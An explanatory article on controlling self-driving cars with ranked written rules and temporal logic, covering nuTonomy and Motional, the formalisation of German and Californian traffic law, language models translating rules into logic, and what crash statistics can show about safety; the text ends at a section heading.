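# Rule-based and formal-logic control of self-driving cars: what can be proved and what it costs to write the rules by hand

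## How a self-driving car decides, and where written rules enter

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, braking and accelerating. Many times a second, it has to decide what the car does next, such as carry on, slow down, change lane or wait. Engineers have two broad approaches to this. They can write explicit rules for how the car should behave, ranked by importance, and program the car to follow them. Or they can train a model on recorded driving, or by trial and error in simulation, and let the model choose. Many real systems combine the two.

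Written rules are appealing largely because people can read them. If the rules are also in a formal language, one exact enough for a computer to check, engineers can sometimes prove that the car's software follows them, provided certain assumptions hold. But somebody has to write the rules, and in many traffic situations two sensible rules conflict and no driver could follow both.

### From sensors to steering: the double-parked van

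Suppose a self-driving car is driving down a city street with one lane each way and a solid line between them. A delivery van double-parked ahead blocks most of the car's lane. Engineers call the car whose decisions they are discussing the *ego vehicle*, to distinguish it from other traffic.

The classic design splits the ego vehicle's work into stages that run in sequence. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, lists them as sensors, perception, tracking, prediction and planning. Hu works for Motional, a robotaxi company whose *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes what such stages do in a current car.

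Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) detect the van. Perception software combines their readings into a three-dimensional picture of the street and labels each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or traffic signal. Meanwhile, the car locates itself on a stored map of the lanes, the traffic controls and the places where people walk.

The software then tracks each object and predicts where it will go. If the van's driver is unloading parcels, the van will stay there for minutes, and the self-driving car should go round it. If the van is last in a queue at a red light, it will move off shortly, and the car should not pull out past it. The software also has to predict the movements of the oncoming car and of anyone who may step out from behind the van.

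The *planner* is the part of the software that then uses the sensor data to choose a trajectory. A *trajectory* is a path together with its timing, which gives the car's position and speed at each moment. The ego vehicle could stop behind the van and wait, or squeeze past inside its own lane with a few centimetres to spare. It could also cross the solid line and pass with plenty of room, either at once or after the oncoming car has gone by. These last two manoeuvres may follow the same path, but crossing at once would cause a head-on crash, so the definition has to include timing.

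Control software turns the chosen trajectory into commands. A drive-by-wire interface, which uses electronic signals instead of mechanical linkages, sends them to the steering, brakes and motor. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data. Motional's car also has a separate emergency braking system, with its own sensing and control hardware, that runs in parallel as a last defence against hitting something in front.

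The stages make the system easier to take apart and inspect, but they also lose information. Hu points out that each stage passes on only the information engineers chose, and that small errors in perception grow as they pass through prediction into planning. If the perception stage outputs "stationary vehicle" and omits the open rear door, no planner downstream can allow for the door, however good its rules are.

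### What the planner works to

A *specification* is an exact statement of what the car must do or avoid. "Keep at least half a metre from every other vehicle at all times" is a specification, unlike the advice "be careful around parked vans", because a computer can work out whether any trajectory complies, given the positions of the other vehicles.

Engineers can treat such a statement as a *hard constraint* or a *soft constraint*. A hard constraint rules out every trajectory that breaks it. A soft constraint only counts against a trajectory, so the planner may still choose it if the alternatives are worse. If the solid line is a hard constraint, the ego vehicle will wait behind the van until the van leaves, but if it is soft, the vehicle can cross the line to go round. In a bad enough situation, every available trajectory breaks at least one hard constraint, which leaves the planner with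 no trajectory to choose.

For that reason, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, did not rule out any outcome. They observed that sometimes every outcome is catastrophic and the car must still pick the least catastrophic one. Their "rulebooks" are ranked sets of rules, each with a score for how badly an outcome breaks it. The rulebooks were developed at the company whose taxis are discussed below.

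A *learned planner* makes its choices with a model trained on data or through practice. Motional says its models learn both by imitating expert drivers and by driving billions of simulated miles, in which the training program rewards or penalises what they do. Engineers decide what to reward, so the planner still depends on human judgement about good driving, but nobody writes down what it should do about a van.

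*End-to-end driving* goes further and merges the stages. NVIDIA describes it as a unified model that takes in sensor input and produces trajectories. The two terms overlap, but a learned planner can also sit at the end of an otherwise classic sequence of stages. Knowing that a car uses AI reveals very little about how it decides, because even a car whose planner runs entirely on written rules may depend on machine learning to recognise a van.

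### nuTonomy's taxis in Singapore

The case that made the contrast well known began in August 2016, when nuTonomy, a company spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started carrying passengers in Singapore's One-North business district. Stone (2016), in *nuTonomy beats Uber in the race*, called it the world's first public trial of a self-driving taxi service. According to *After Mastering Singapore's Streets* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2017), six cars worked about 6 kilometres of road, and a limited group of commuters, picked from thousands of applicants, could hail them. A safety driver sat ready to take over.

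nuTonomy's planner followed a ranking. At the top stood "don't hit pedestrians", then "don't hit other vehicles", then "don't hit objects". Rules such as "maintain speed when safe" and "don't cross the centerline" carried less weight, and a comfortable ride less still. The car tried to keep all of them, and when it could not, it broke the less important ones first.

The planner generated a large number of candidate paths with RRT*, a variant of the "rapidly exploring random tree" algorithm. RRT* grows a tree of possible movements outward from the car's present position. It picks points at random, links each to a branch that can reach it, and rearranges the branches when a new point gives a better route to a place the tree already reaches. A single piece of decision-making software then evaluated each path and selected the one that best fitted the ranking. IEEE Spectrum gives an example close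 to the double-parked van, in which a car idling at the roadside partly blocks the lane and nuTonomy's taxi crosses the centreline to get round it without losing speed.

The company used machine learning to interpret sensor data but not to make decisions. "Machine learning is like a black box," Doug Parker, its chief operating officer, told IEEE Spectrum. According to the magazine, formal logic offered "provable guarantees" that the car would obey the rules it needed to stay safe, even in situations it was otherwise unprepared for, and used code that a human could read. Karl Iagnemma, the chief executive, spoke of turning specifications into verifiable software. In Giges's *Gear Up for Driverless Taxis*, he called this a "middle ground" and thought it unique in the car industry.

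Parker also said that there would still be some accidents, but that formal logic makes it "very easy" for a company to find out afterwards whether its car did the right thing and, if not, why. One of the test cars had a minor accident that October. IEEE Spectrum mentioned the accident but did not reconstruct it, so it did not serve as a public test of Parker's claim.

If a design lets the car break lower-ranked rules to keep higher ones, no one can prove that the car will keep every rule. At most, one can prove that the planner picks the trajectory that violates the ranked rules least. Even that claim needs qualifying, because a random search with a fraction of a second to run returns the best path it has found, which may not be the best one available. nuTonomy's engineers were more guarded in print than its executives were in interviews. Censi and colleagues reported that the production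 code contained about 15 rules, but they treated the planning process as a "black box" and warned that their description did not necessarily represent the company's products.

Gill Pratt, then head of the Toyota Research Institute, agreed that formal methods hold the promise of provable correctness, meaning a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification under stated assumptions. But he cautioned that they are harder to apply where human drivers and self-driving cars share the road. A proof that a self-driving car will not hit another car has to assume something about what the other car can do, and a human driver may not behave as assumed.

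During a 15-minute ride in a nuTonomy self-driving taxi, IEEE Spectrum's reporter saw cars drift over the centreline, taxis cut across lanes and buses let out crowds of small children. nuTonomy had designed its software to treat all of them as potential hazards. The taxi slowed to a crawl at the slightest sign that a pedestrian might cross, and at times the safety driver had to step in to get it moving again. Such caution can make a car very reliable at following the rule "don't hit pedestrians" but also make it a poor taxi.

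### From nuTonomy to Motional

By 2019 nuTonomy belonged to Aptiv, a car-parts supplier, which also argued for ranked rules. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* used the example of a double-parked truck and a solid line to show why rules need priorities, and claimed that a company could take its cars from country to country without rewriting or retraining their decision-making. Aptiv and Hyundai Motor Group then formed a joint venture, which announced its name, Motional, in August 2020. Motional says its team launched the world's first robotaxi pilot.

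According to Hyundai Motor Group's *Motional's Las Vegas Robotaxi Pilot*, Motional moved from a rule-based design towards an end-to-end one in 2024. The same year, it halted its commercial service and cut roughly 40% of its staff after Aptiv withdrew its funding, as The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026) recounts. Hu's reason for the change in design is that as rules accumulate, they conflict and interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and debugging gets harder. Parker had promised nearly the opposite, though both were describing the product their company was promoting at the time. Aptiv changed course as well, and its *The Key to Truly Humanlike Driving* presents a planner that relies on a neural network "instead of using heuristics".

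Motional's chief executive, Major (2025), argued in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models* that end-to-end driving alone gets perhaps 80 to 95% of the way, which is not enough to remove the driver. Major said the company therefore combines its learned models with "safety backstops". Its 2026 self-assessment still draws perception, planning and control as separate boxes.

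On 2 December 2026 Motional began a paid service in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel. Dnistran reported in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* that it started with a handful of cars. Motional's public argument for their safety, *Safety Drives Us*, rests on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk for a given use in a given setting. The evidence includes simulation, test tracks and more than 2.6 million miles of supervised driving on public roads. TÜV SÜD, an outside assessor, reviewed the argument's structure and supporting evidence. Motional's argument is about how much risk remains, rather than obedience to rules as nuTonomy's was, and it makes no appeal to mathematical proof.

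### Is the rule right, does the planner obey it, does the car see correctly?

People who call a self-driving car safe, or provably safe, often run these three questions together. The van helps to pull them apart.

IEEE Spectrum listed "maintain speed when safe" and "don't cross the centerline" at about the same level. The taxi passes the van if speed ranks higher, and waits, however long that takes, if the centreline does. A proof could show that a planner follows either ranking, but it wouldn't help in choosing between them. That choice requires judgement about law, manners and risk.

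*Does the planner obey the rule?* Proof can help here, because the question is whether software meets an exact statement. nuTonomy's claims about guarantees and readable code concern this question. Engineers can ask the same of a learned planner, but they have no written instructions to reason from, so they rely on testing or add a separate check on the planner's output.

A proof about the planner doesn't show that the car sees the world correctly, because it assumes that the information from perception is accurate. At nuTonomy, that information came partly from machine learning, so the logic depended on the kind of black box that Parker distrusted. If perception had missed a pedestrian, the planner would not have applied its top rule to that person, and it could have satisfied its whole specification while the car hit them.

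In a learned planner, perception and decision-making can be hard to tell apart. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) describes road tests in which Motional and MIT researchers fitted an experimental learned planner with a display of the concepts behind its choices. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it, because the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. On another run, the car detected a cyclist and braked, as it should have. The display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and later analysis found that a backup safety system had done the braking.

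## Translating traffic law into formal logic

Before engineers can prove that a planner obeys a traffic rule, they need an exact statement of the rule, and much of traffic law is inexact. For example, Section 4(1) of Germany's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (StVO), says that drivers must "in der Regel" (as a rule) keep a large enough gap to stop even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes, according to the text reproduced by DRK Saarland, a regional branch of the Red Cross. Human drivers manage with this, but a computer can't evaluate it because it gives no distance and doesn't list the exceptions. BGN, a German accident insurer, calls the section "recht unkonkret" (rather unspecific).

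### Always, eventually, until, once

Engineers usually translate traffic law into *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. Its formulas start from simple statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "a pedestrian is on the road". Connectives (and, or, not, if–then) combine these statements, and temporal operators specify when they hold.

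| Operator | Meaning | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds at every moment from now on | the car stays below the speed limit |
| F p (eventually) | p holds at some later moment | the car reaches its destination |
| p U q (until) | p holds until q happens | the car slows down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement |
| O p (once) | p held at some earlier moment | the car stood still before it crossed the stop line |

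*Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 review by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, with co-authors from Motional, gives the pedestrian example as G(pedestrian on road → (slow down U pedestrian on pavement)), where the arrow means "if–then". In standard temporal logic, "p until q" is true only if q eventually happens, so a pedestrian who never leaves the road makes the formula false, whatever the car does.

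The formula is written in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which covers only the order of events. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) adds time limits, so "slow down U[0,5] stop" means the car slows to a stop within five seconds. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) adds real-valued quantities, so a speed limit can be written as G[0,T](v < v_max), where v is the car's speed and T is the length of the drive.

### How far a rule is kept or broken

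STL also gives each formula a number, its *robustness*, which measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates it. A positive number means the formula holds, and a negative number means it fails. For the comparison v < 50, robustness at any moment is 50 minus the speed. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the whole period, since one bad moment is enough to break the rule, and "eventually" takes the largest. "p until q" takes the smaller of q's value at each moment and p's lowest value up to then, and its robustness is the largest of these results.

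Take a car that drives for four seconds under a limit of 50 km/h:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 46 | 49 | 53 | 51 | 48 |
| 50 minus speed | 4 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 2 |

The robustness of "always below 50" is the smallest number in the bottom row, −3, so the car broke the limit by 3 km/h. A more lenient rule, G F[0,2](v < 50), only requires the car to be below 50 at some point in every two-second window. The largest values in the windows that start at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds are 4, 1, 2, 2 and 2 (the end of the drive cuts the last two windows short). The smallest of these is 1, so the same drive passes. One can turn robustness into a violation score by dropping the minus sign from negative values and counting positive values as zero. The car then scores 3 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

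Robustness does not measure how long a violation lasts, so a car that touches 53 km/h for a moment gets the same −3 as one that cruises at 53 for an hour. If a formula joins a speed rule and a distance rule with "and", the calculation compares kilometres per hour with metres, and the result depends on the units unless somebody rescales them. Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *MakSafe* that many formal checks evaluate a trajectory only at regular instants, so they may need very fine sampling to catch a brief event.

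### The safe-distance rule, from sentence to formula

In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich translated section 4(1) into MTL in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They first collected the legal sources: the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (the treaty on which many national codes rest), court decisions and a legal commentary. Before translating the rule into logic, they restated it in more exact prose that German lawyers could read and check. In their version, the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and removes that distance, the ego vehicle has a fixed time to restore it.

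Next came the *predicates*, statements about particular vehicles that are true or false at a given moment. Two vehicles are in the same lane if their bodies overlap at least one common lane, so a car that straddles a line is in two lanes at once. The other vehicle is in front if its rear bumper is further along the road than the ego vehicle's front bumper. And the ego vehicle keeps a safe distance if the gap between those bumpers is larger than

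d = v²/(2b) − v_p²/(2b_p) + v·t

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, b its maximum deceleration and t its reaction time, while v_p and b_p are the speed and maximum deceleration of the vehicle in front. The first term is the distance the ego vehicle needs to brake to a stop. The second is the distance the vehicle in front covers while braking, and the third is the distance the ego vehicle covers before its brakes act. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's model of safe driving, uses a similar formula. The Munich group set b to 10 m/s², b_p to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. For two cars at 100 km/h, that gives 38.6 − 36.7 + 8.3, or about 10 metres.

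The complete rule, with the names slightly shortened, is:

```
G( same_lane(ego, other) ∧ in_front(ego, other)
   ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in(other, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(other, ego)) )
   → keeps_safe_distance(ego, other) )
```

The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not", P means "at the previous moment", and O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds". The innermost part, "cutting in now but not a moment ago", is true only at the instant a cut-in starts. If a cut-in started in the last three seconds, the "if" half of the formula is false and the rule imposes no requirement. Otherwise the safe distance applies.

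Suppose both cars are doing 100 km/h and the other one starts to pull in 6 metres ahead. The gap is now too short, but the exemption applies. If the ego vehicle slows steadily to 96 km/h over the next three seconds, the gap grows to about 7.7 metres. The required distance falls to about 6.8 metres, because a slower car needs less room, so the ego vehicle complies with the rule again when the exemption ends. However, the formula would also allow the ego vehicle to accelerate towards the other car for the first second or two, provided that it restored the gap in time.

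The words "as a rule" in the legal text allow exceptions without listing them, but the formula allows exactly one. If a court accepted another exception, its ruling would conflict with the formula.

The 10 metres also depend heavily on how one reads the sentence. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds may suit a computer, but with a full second the formula gives almost 30 metres. Austrian courts require about the same of human drivers. The settled case law in JUSLINE's *RS Lvwg 2021/4/22 LVwG-S-985/001-2020* (2021) sets the minimum gap, in metres, at three tenths of the speed in km/h. Both figures assume that the vehicle in front needs some distance to stop. If it hits something and stops dead, the car behind needs its whole stopping distance. Even with emergency braking on a dry road, that is 80 metres from 100 km/h, according to BGN.

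### Motorways, junctions and how people actually drive

The Munich group formalised other motorway rules in the same way, including speed limits, the ban on overtaking on the right and the duty to leave a lane free for emergency vehicles in a traffic jam. They then checked whether more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, obeyed eight rules. They found that 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits, and 37% obeyed all eight.

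Many German drivers probably tailgate, given how short a gap the formula allows at equal speeds. But the formula requires a much longer gap when a car is closing in on the one ahead. A driver at 130 km/h behind a lorry at 80 needs about 53 metres, even if the driver is about to pull out and overtake. The recordings don't show whether such a driver broke the law or only violated the formula.

Rules written in exact notation can still contain ordinary slips. Section 4(1) also forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason, and Maierhofer and colleagues define a predicate for unnecessary braking. As printed, it has the form "if the vehicle is decelerating, then one of these two bad cases holds". In logic, an if–then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the printed predicate classifies every car that cruises or accelerates as braking unnecessarily.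 Maierhofer and colleagues plainly meant "and" instead of "if–then", and their software can't have followed the printed version, since 95% of the recorded vehicles passed this rule.

Junctions are harder, because more depends on what happened earlier. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) covers stop signs, traffic lights, priority signs, left turns and the German rule that traffic from the right goes first. Its stop-sign rule uses the operator "once" to require that a car passing the stop line has, at some earlier point, stood still in front of the line for three seconds. LTL can't express such a duration. The yellow-light rule also needs the operator "since". A car may not cross on yellow if, at every moment since the light changed, it could have stopped without braking harder than 4 m/s².

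About 90% of the vehicles in recordings from two German junctions passed the stop-sign rule, which is low, according to the paper, because most of them never faced a stop sign and so passed by default. Most of those that failed rolled slowly over the line, or stopped on it or just past it. The five rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police officers' signals, and assume that the ego vehicle has a clear view of the junction, so a planner could satisfy all of them and still be unfit for a city street.

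### Proving that the checker matches the definition

Another line of work uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In 2015, Rizaldi and Althoff formalised some of the Vienna Convention's rules for highways in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*. They were concerned with liability, and argued that if a manufacturer can prove that its car always satisfies the rules, the car cannot be responsible for a collision.

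Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) carried this through to running software in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. They first wrote the rules with placeholders for vague concepts such as "safe distance". They then replaced each placeholder with a definition in terms of position, speed and acceleration, and used Isabelle to verify the replacement and generate the monitoring code. This removes the programming errors that can arise when people translate definitions into code by hand. It wouldn't by itself have caught the slip about braking, because somebody would still have had to think of stating, and then trying to prove, that a cruising car isn't braking.

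### Deriving a duty instead of judging a trajectory

A temporal-logic monitor checks a trajectory against the rules. In *logic programming*, the program instead takes facts about the present situation and derives what each vehicle must do. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, starts from a question and searches backwards for facts that support an answer. *Answer set programming* (ASP) has a similar notation, but its solver finds whole sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules at once.

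Karimi and Duggirala, in *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, used ASP for the part of California's driver handbook that deals with junctions without stop or yield signs. The handbook tells drivers to yield to traffic already in the intersection, and the program has a matching rule:

```
mustYieldToForRule(V1, V2, yieldToInside) :-
    atTheIntersection(V1), inTheIntersection(V2).
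```

The sign ":-" means "if". Anyone can compare the program with the handbook sentence by sentence, and the whole set of rules takes only about 150 lines. In such programs, "not entered(V)" is true whenever the program cannot derive that V has entered. This makes exceptions easy to write, but it also means that the program treats a car that perception has missed as absent.

ASP has no built-in operators for time, so Karimi and Duggirala attached a time stamp to each event. Two cars arrive "at the same time" if they enter a box in front of the junction (4 metres long in their example) during the same time step. Maierhofer and colleagues call this kind of encoding a workaround because it hides the timing inside the predicates.

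Karimi and Duggirala used their rules to control cars in CARLA, a driving simulator, and judged the results by watching the traffic. More cars got through than with the simulator's own method, which lets one vehicle cross at a time. But the rules can deadlock in a situation that human drivers resolve by waving to each other. If four cars arrive together from four directions, each must wait for the one on its right to enter, so none of them ever moves.

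### Vague words, exceptions and borders

The Munich group argues that traffic law is vague because courts have to judge cases on poor evidence, and that this reason weakens once cars record everything around them. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, see the vagueness as deliberate. Drafters choose words like "reasonable distance" and "due care" so that a rule can cover situations they did not foresee. On this view, the law still needs vague terms even with better recordings, and a fixed threshold removes flexibility the drafters wanted.

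Engineers define imprecise legal terms by picking thresholds. For the Munich group, "endangering" another car at a junction partly means being in its path less than one second before it arrives. For Karimi and Duggirala, a road is "on the right" if it meets one's own at an angle between 30 and 150 degrees, and at one junction in Sacramento two roads qualify at once. Small changes in definitions like these can change how a trajectory is judged, as ScenicRules, a benchmark for ranked driving rules, also reports.

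Legislators sometimes supply the number themselves. Under the StVO, as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, a driver who is allowed out in wintry conditions without winter tyres must leave a gap in metres of at least half the speedometer reading. In Austria, according to the government page *Safety distance* (oesterreich.gv.at), a car overtaking a cyclist must leave 1.5 metres in built-up areas and 2 metres elsewhere, but a car passing a stationary vehicle, such as the double-parked van, must leave a distance "appropriate to the traffic conditions".

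Exceptions are easy to write down one at a time, but each makes one rule depend on another. After a cut-in, the safe-distance rule may force the ego vehicle to brake when the braking rule could forbid it, so the Munich group added an exemption to the braking rule for a car that has lost its safe distance. Changing the definition of safe distance then also changes when a car may brake hard. In California's handbook, the special rule often overrides the general one. At a T-junction, for example, traffic on the through road goes first, even if the car on the side road is on its right. The handbook's "yield" can mean slowing down, moving over to the right or, for a car facing downhill on a steep narrow road, reversing up the slope. Karimi and Duggirala concluded that one has to formalise the handbook separately for each kind of situation.

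When two provisions conflict and nobody has written an exception, the formula that joins them is false for every trajectory, so plain temporal logic gives no basis for choosing among them. Rulebooks and other rankings are meant to resolve such conflicts.

Some differences between countries are only numerical, and an engineer can handle them by changing a parameter. For example, CEDR, the association of European road directors, quotes a European directive that recommends a two-second gap for cars in major road tunnels, about 56 metres at 100 km/h, and twice that for heavy vehicles. Other differences require a different formula. At an unsigned crossroads in California, the first car to arrive goes first, and the car on the right has priority only in a tie. In the German formalisation, order of arrival does not matter, so a car that arrives first from the left must still not endanger one coming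 from the right. Aptiv's promise of crossing borders without rewriting the decision-making therefore seems optimistic, at least if the decision-making includes the rules.

Nobody seems to have formalised a complete traffic code. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) wrote in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* that there was not yet a consistent set of rules even for one limited driving environment. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, still described encoding a whole code as arduous and found that researchers usually start with a subset.

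### Language models as translators

Because translating traffic rules by hand is slow, researchers have tried using large language models to do it. The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* describes TR2MTL, a 2024 system that translates rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into MTL. Using GPT-4 and a prompt that made the model reason step by step, its translations were about 73% accurate.

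Zin and colleagues used harder material, twenty rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. They asked GPT-4.1, already an old model when the study appeared, to translate the rules from English into Prolog, using a list of 60 existing predicates to which it could add others. They tested three prompts. The first included nineteen worked examples and gave the rules in ordinary English. The second gave both the examples and the rules in a simplified, logic-like English. The third had no examples but divided the task into four stages: identify who must do what, describe the traffic scene, map the rule to logic, and write the Prolog. The researchers graded every translation by hand.

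The four-stage prompt got 15 of the 20 rules right, compared with 12 for ordinary English and 11 for simplified English. With so few rules, the ranking could easily change in another test. One rule concerned a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, and the model replaced "or" with "and" in the ordinary-English version. No version captured the reasoning in a rule that drivers must not start to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. All three versions failed on a rule about what a pedestrian may trust drivers to do, and on one stating that crossing the line does not count as a breach of a different ban. Neither is a command to a driver, so there is no obvious action to permit or forbid.

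Other weaknesses came partly from Prolog, which has no temporal operators. The model tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban. It often wrote "unless" clauses correctly but did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes priority. It translated vague terms into predicates such as "safe distance" with no number attached. One of the twenty rules allows drivers to cross a solid line "only in exceptional cases". Its four-stage translation passed, but someone must still decide whether a double-parked van is an exceptional case.

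Models do much better on text written as instructions. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a system that translates instructions into LTL and requests the user's help when its uncertainty is too high. With target accuracies of 95, 97 and 99%, it reached 94.4, 96.8 and 99.2% and requested help in fewer than one case in 200. Its guarantee holds for instructions that resemble those used to calibrate it. Newer models would presumably also improve on the results for traffic law, but even a stronger model can't find the right threshold for "safe" if no legislator or court has set one.

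### Why no proof reaches the legislator's intent

A computer can check whether a trajectory, which is a list of positions and speeds, satisfies a logical formula, and Isabelle can prove that the checking program evaluates the formula correctly. Neither can check whether the formula matches what the law intended, because that intent isn't stated formally. Karimi and Duggirala faced this problem when they considered how to measure their model's accuracy. They would count an error whenever the program told a car to stop and the handbook "did not intend so", or the reverse. To count those errors automatically, they would need a second formal statement of what the handbook intended, and that statement could also be wrong.

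People can still narrow the gap. The Munich group's restatements help because lawyers who can't read MTL can still read them and object to a figure such as "three seconds". Engineers can also test a formula on cases with an agreed answer, as the same group did with hand-made junction scenarios. Both methods find mistakes, but neither can show that none remain.

This weakens the argument from liability. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, a later tutorial from the Munich group, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues maintain that compliance with traffic rules "can be fully controlled" unless other road users break them. Engineers can hope to prove this about formalised rules. But a judge in a collision case applies section 4(1) itself, including "as a rule", and may find that 10 metres at 100 km/h was too little, so the manufacturer could lose even with a valid proof.

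## Building controllers that are proved to obey their rules

Once engineers have written a traffic rule as a formula, they still have to show that their car obeys it. They can drive the car for millions of miles and count the failures, or they can try to prove beforehand that it will obey the rule. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued that driving alone isn't enough. They worked at Mobileye and had an alternative to promote, since the same paper introduced the company's own formal model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but readers can check the arithmetic behind their argument.

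### How far a test drive would have to go

Suppose a car has a small probability p of a fatal crash in each hour of driving, independently of every other hour, and testers drive it for 1/p hours. On average they will see one fatal crash. The chance that they see none is

(1 − p)^(1/p)

The paper's lemma shows that this probability is at least e⁻², or about 14%, whenever p is below 0.1. This is because 1 − p is at least e^(−2p) in that range, and raising both sides to the power 1/p gives the bound. For very small p the probability is higher, close to e⁻¹, or 37%. So a car that causes an average of one death per million hours has a better than one-in-three chance of finishing a million-hour test without causing any, which is the same result a car that never kills anyone would get.

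Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human fatality rate at one per million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a million hours is 30 million miles. They assumed that society would accept only machines a thousand times safer, which means one fatality per billion hours and 30 billion miles of testing. Both distances are minimums, because 95% confidence would require driving about three times as far without a death (e⁻³ is about 5%). They also argue that testing has to start again after a change to even one line of the planning code, since the new line may cause a new failure.

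The paper also rejects simulation as a solution. Engineers may confirm that a simulator predicts one planner's crash rate, then install a new planner that occasionally confuses human drivers by behaving oddly. If the simulator doesn't model that confusion, it won't predict the resulting crashes.

### What the crash records can settle

When the paper appeared, 30 million driverless miles was a long way off. In 2020, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, drove only 74,000 miles in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026.

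*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared roughly the first 50 million of those miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Companies have had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 incidents involving highly automated vehicles and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60 to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

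Some of that gap has nothing to do with driving skill. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Judging what people would report to the police is also subjective. But studies using other methods agree. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance pricing, cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. A mileage test can settle whether a fleet has fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers do.

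Fifty million miles is too few to estimate the rate of rarer crashes precisely. The IIHS study found three crashes with cyclists, which gives a rate between about two-fifths of the human rate and nearly four times it. More driving narrowed that range. In its data up to March 2026, covering 220.6 million miles, Waymo counts nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 56 expected from its human benchmark.

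Deaths are rarer still. The human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, about one per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence of a lower death rate, because a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record. Waymo's later data combine deaths with serious injuries, and imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. At the human rate in the IIHS data, about five fatal crashes would be expected over that distance. Waymo's three crashes would be good evidence of a lower death rate if none were fatal, but weak evidence if all were.

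Demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours by driving would take 30 billion miles. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace 30 billion miles would take over 140 years. But that distance depends on Mobileye's assumption that self-driving cars should be a thousand times safer than human drivers. If society accepted cars ten times safer, the same calculation would give 300 million miles, which is close to what Waymo has already driven.

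Logically, testing does restart with every software change, but results from earlier versions are still statistical evidence about the new one. Teoh and colleagues point out that earlier studies found crash rates 64% lower for Google's cars in 2017 and 55% lower for Waymo's in 2024, so the advantage has lasted through years of new software and new cities. The next update is therefore less likely to erase that advantage suddenly. A rare new fault is still possible, because each figure is an average over many versions.

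The evidence also covers little besides Waymo, the only company that publishes enough mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which is possible for every company that reports crashes, but this method doesn't give crash rates. The evidence is further limited because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have noted. A company must also put driverless cars among the public before it can collect any driverless miles, so it needs some other argument that the cars are safe enough to start.

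### Synthesis: driving as a game

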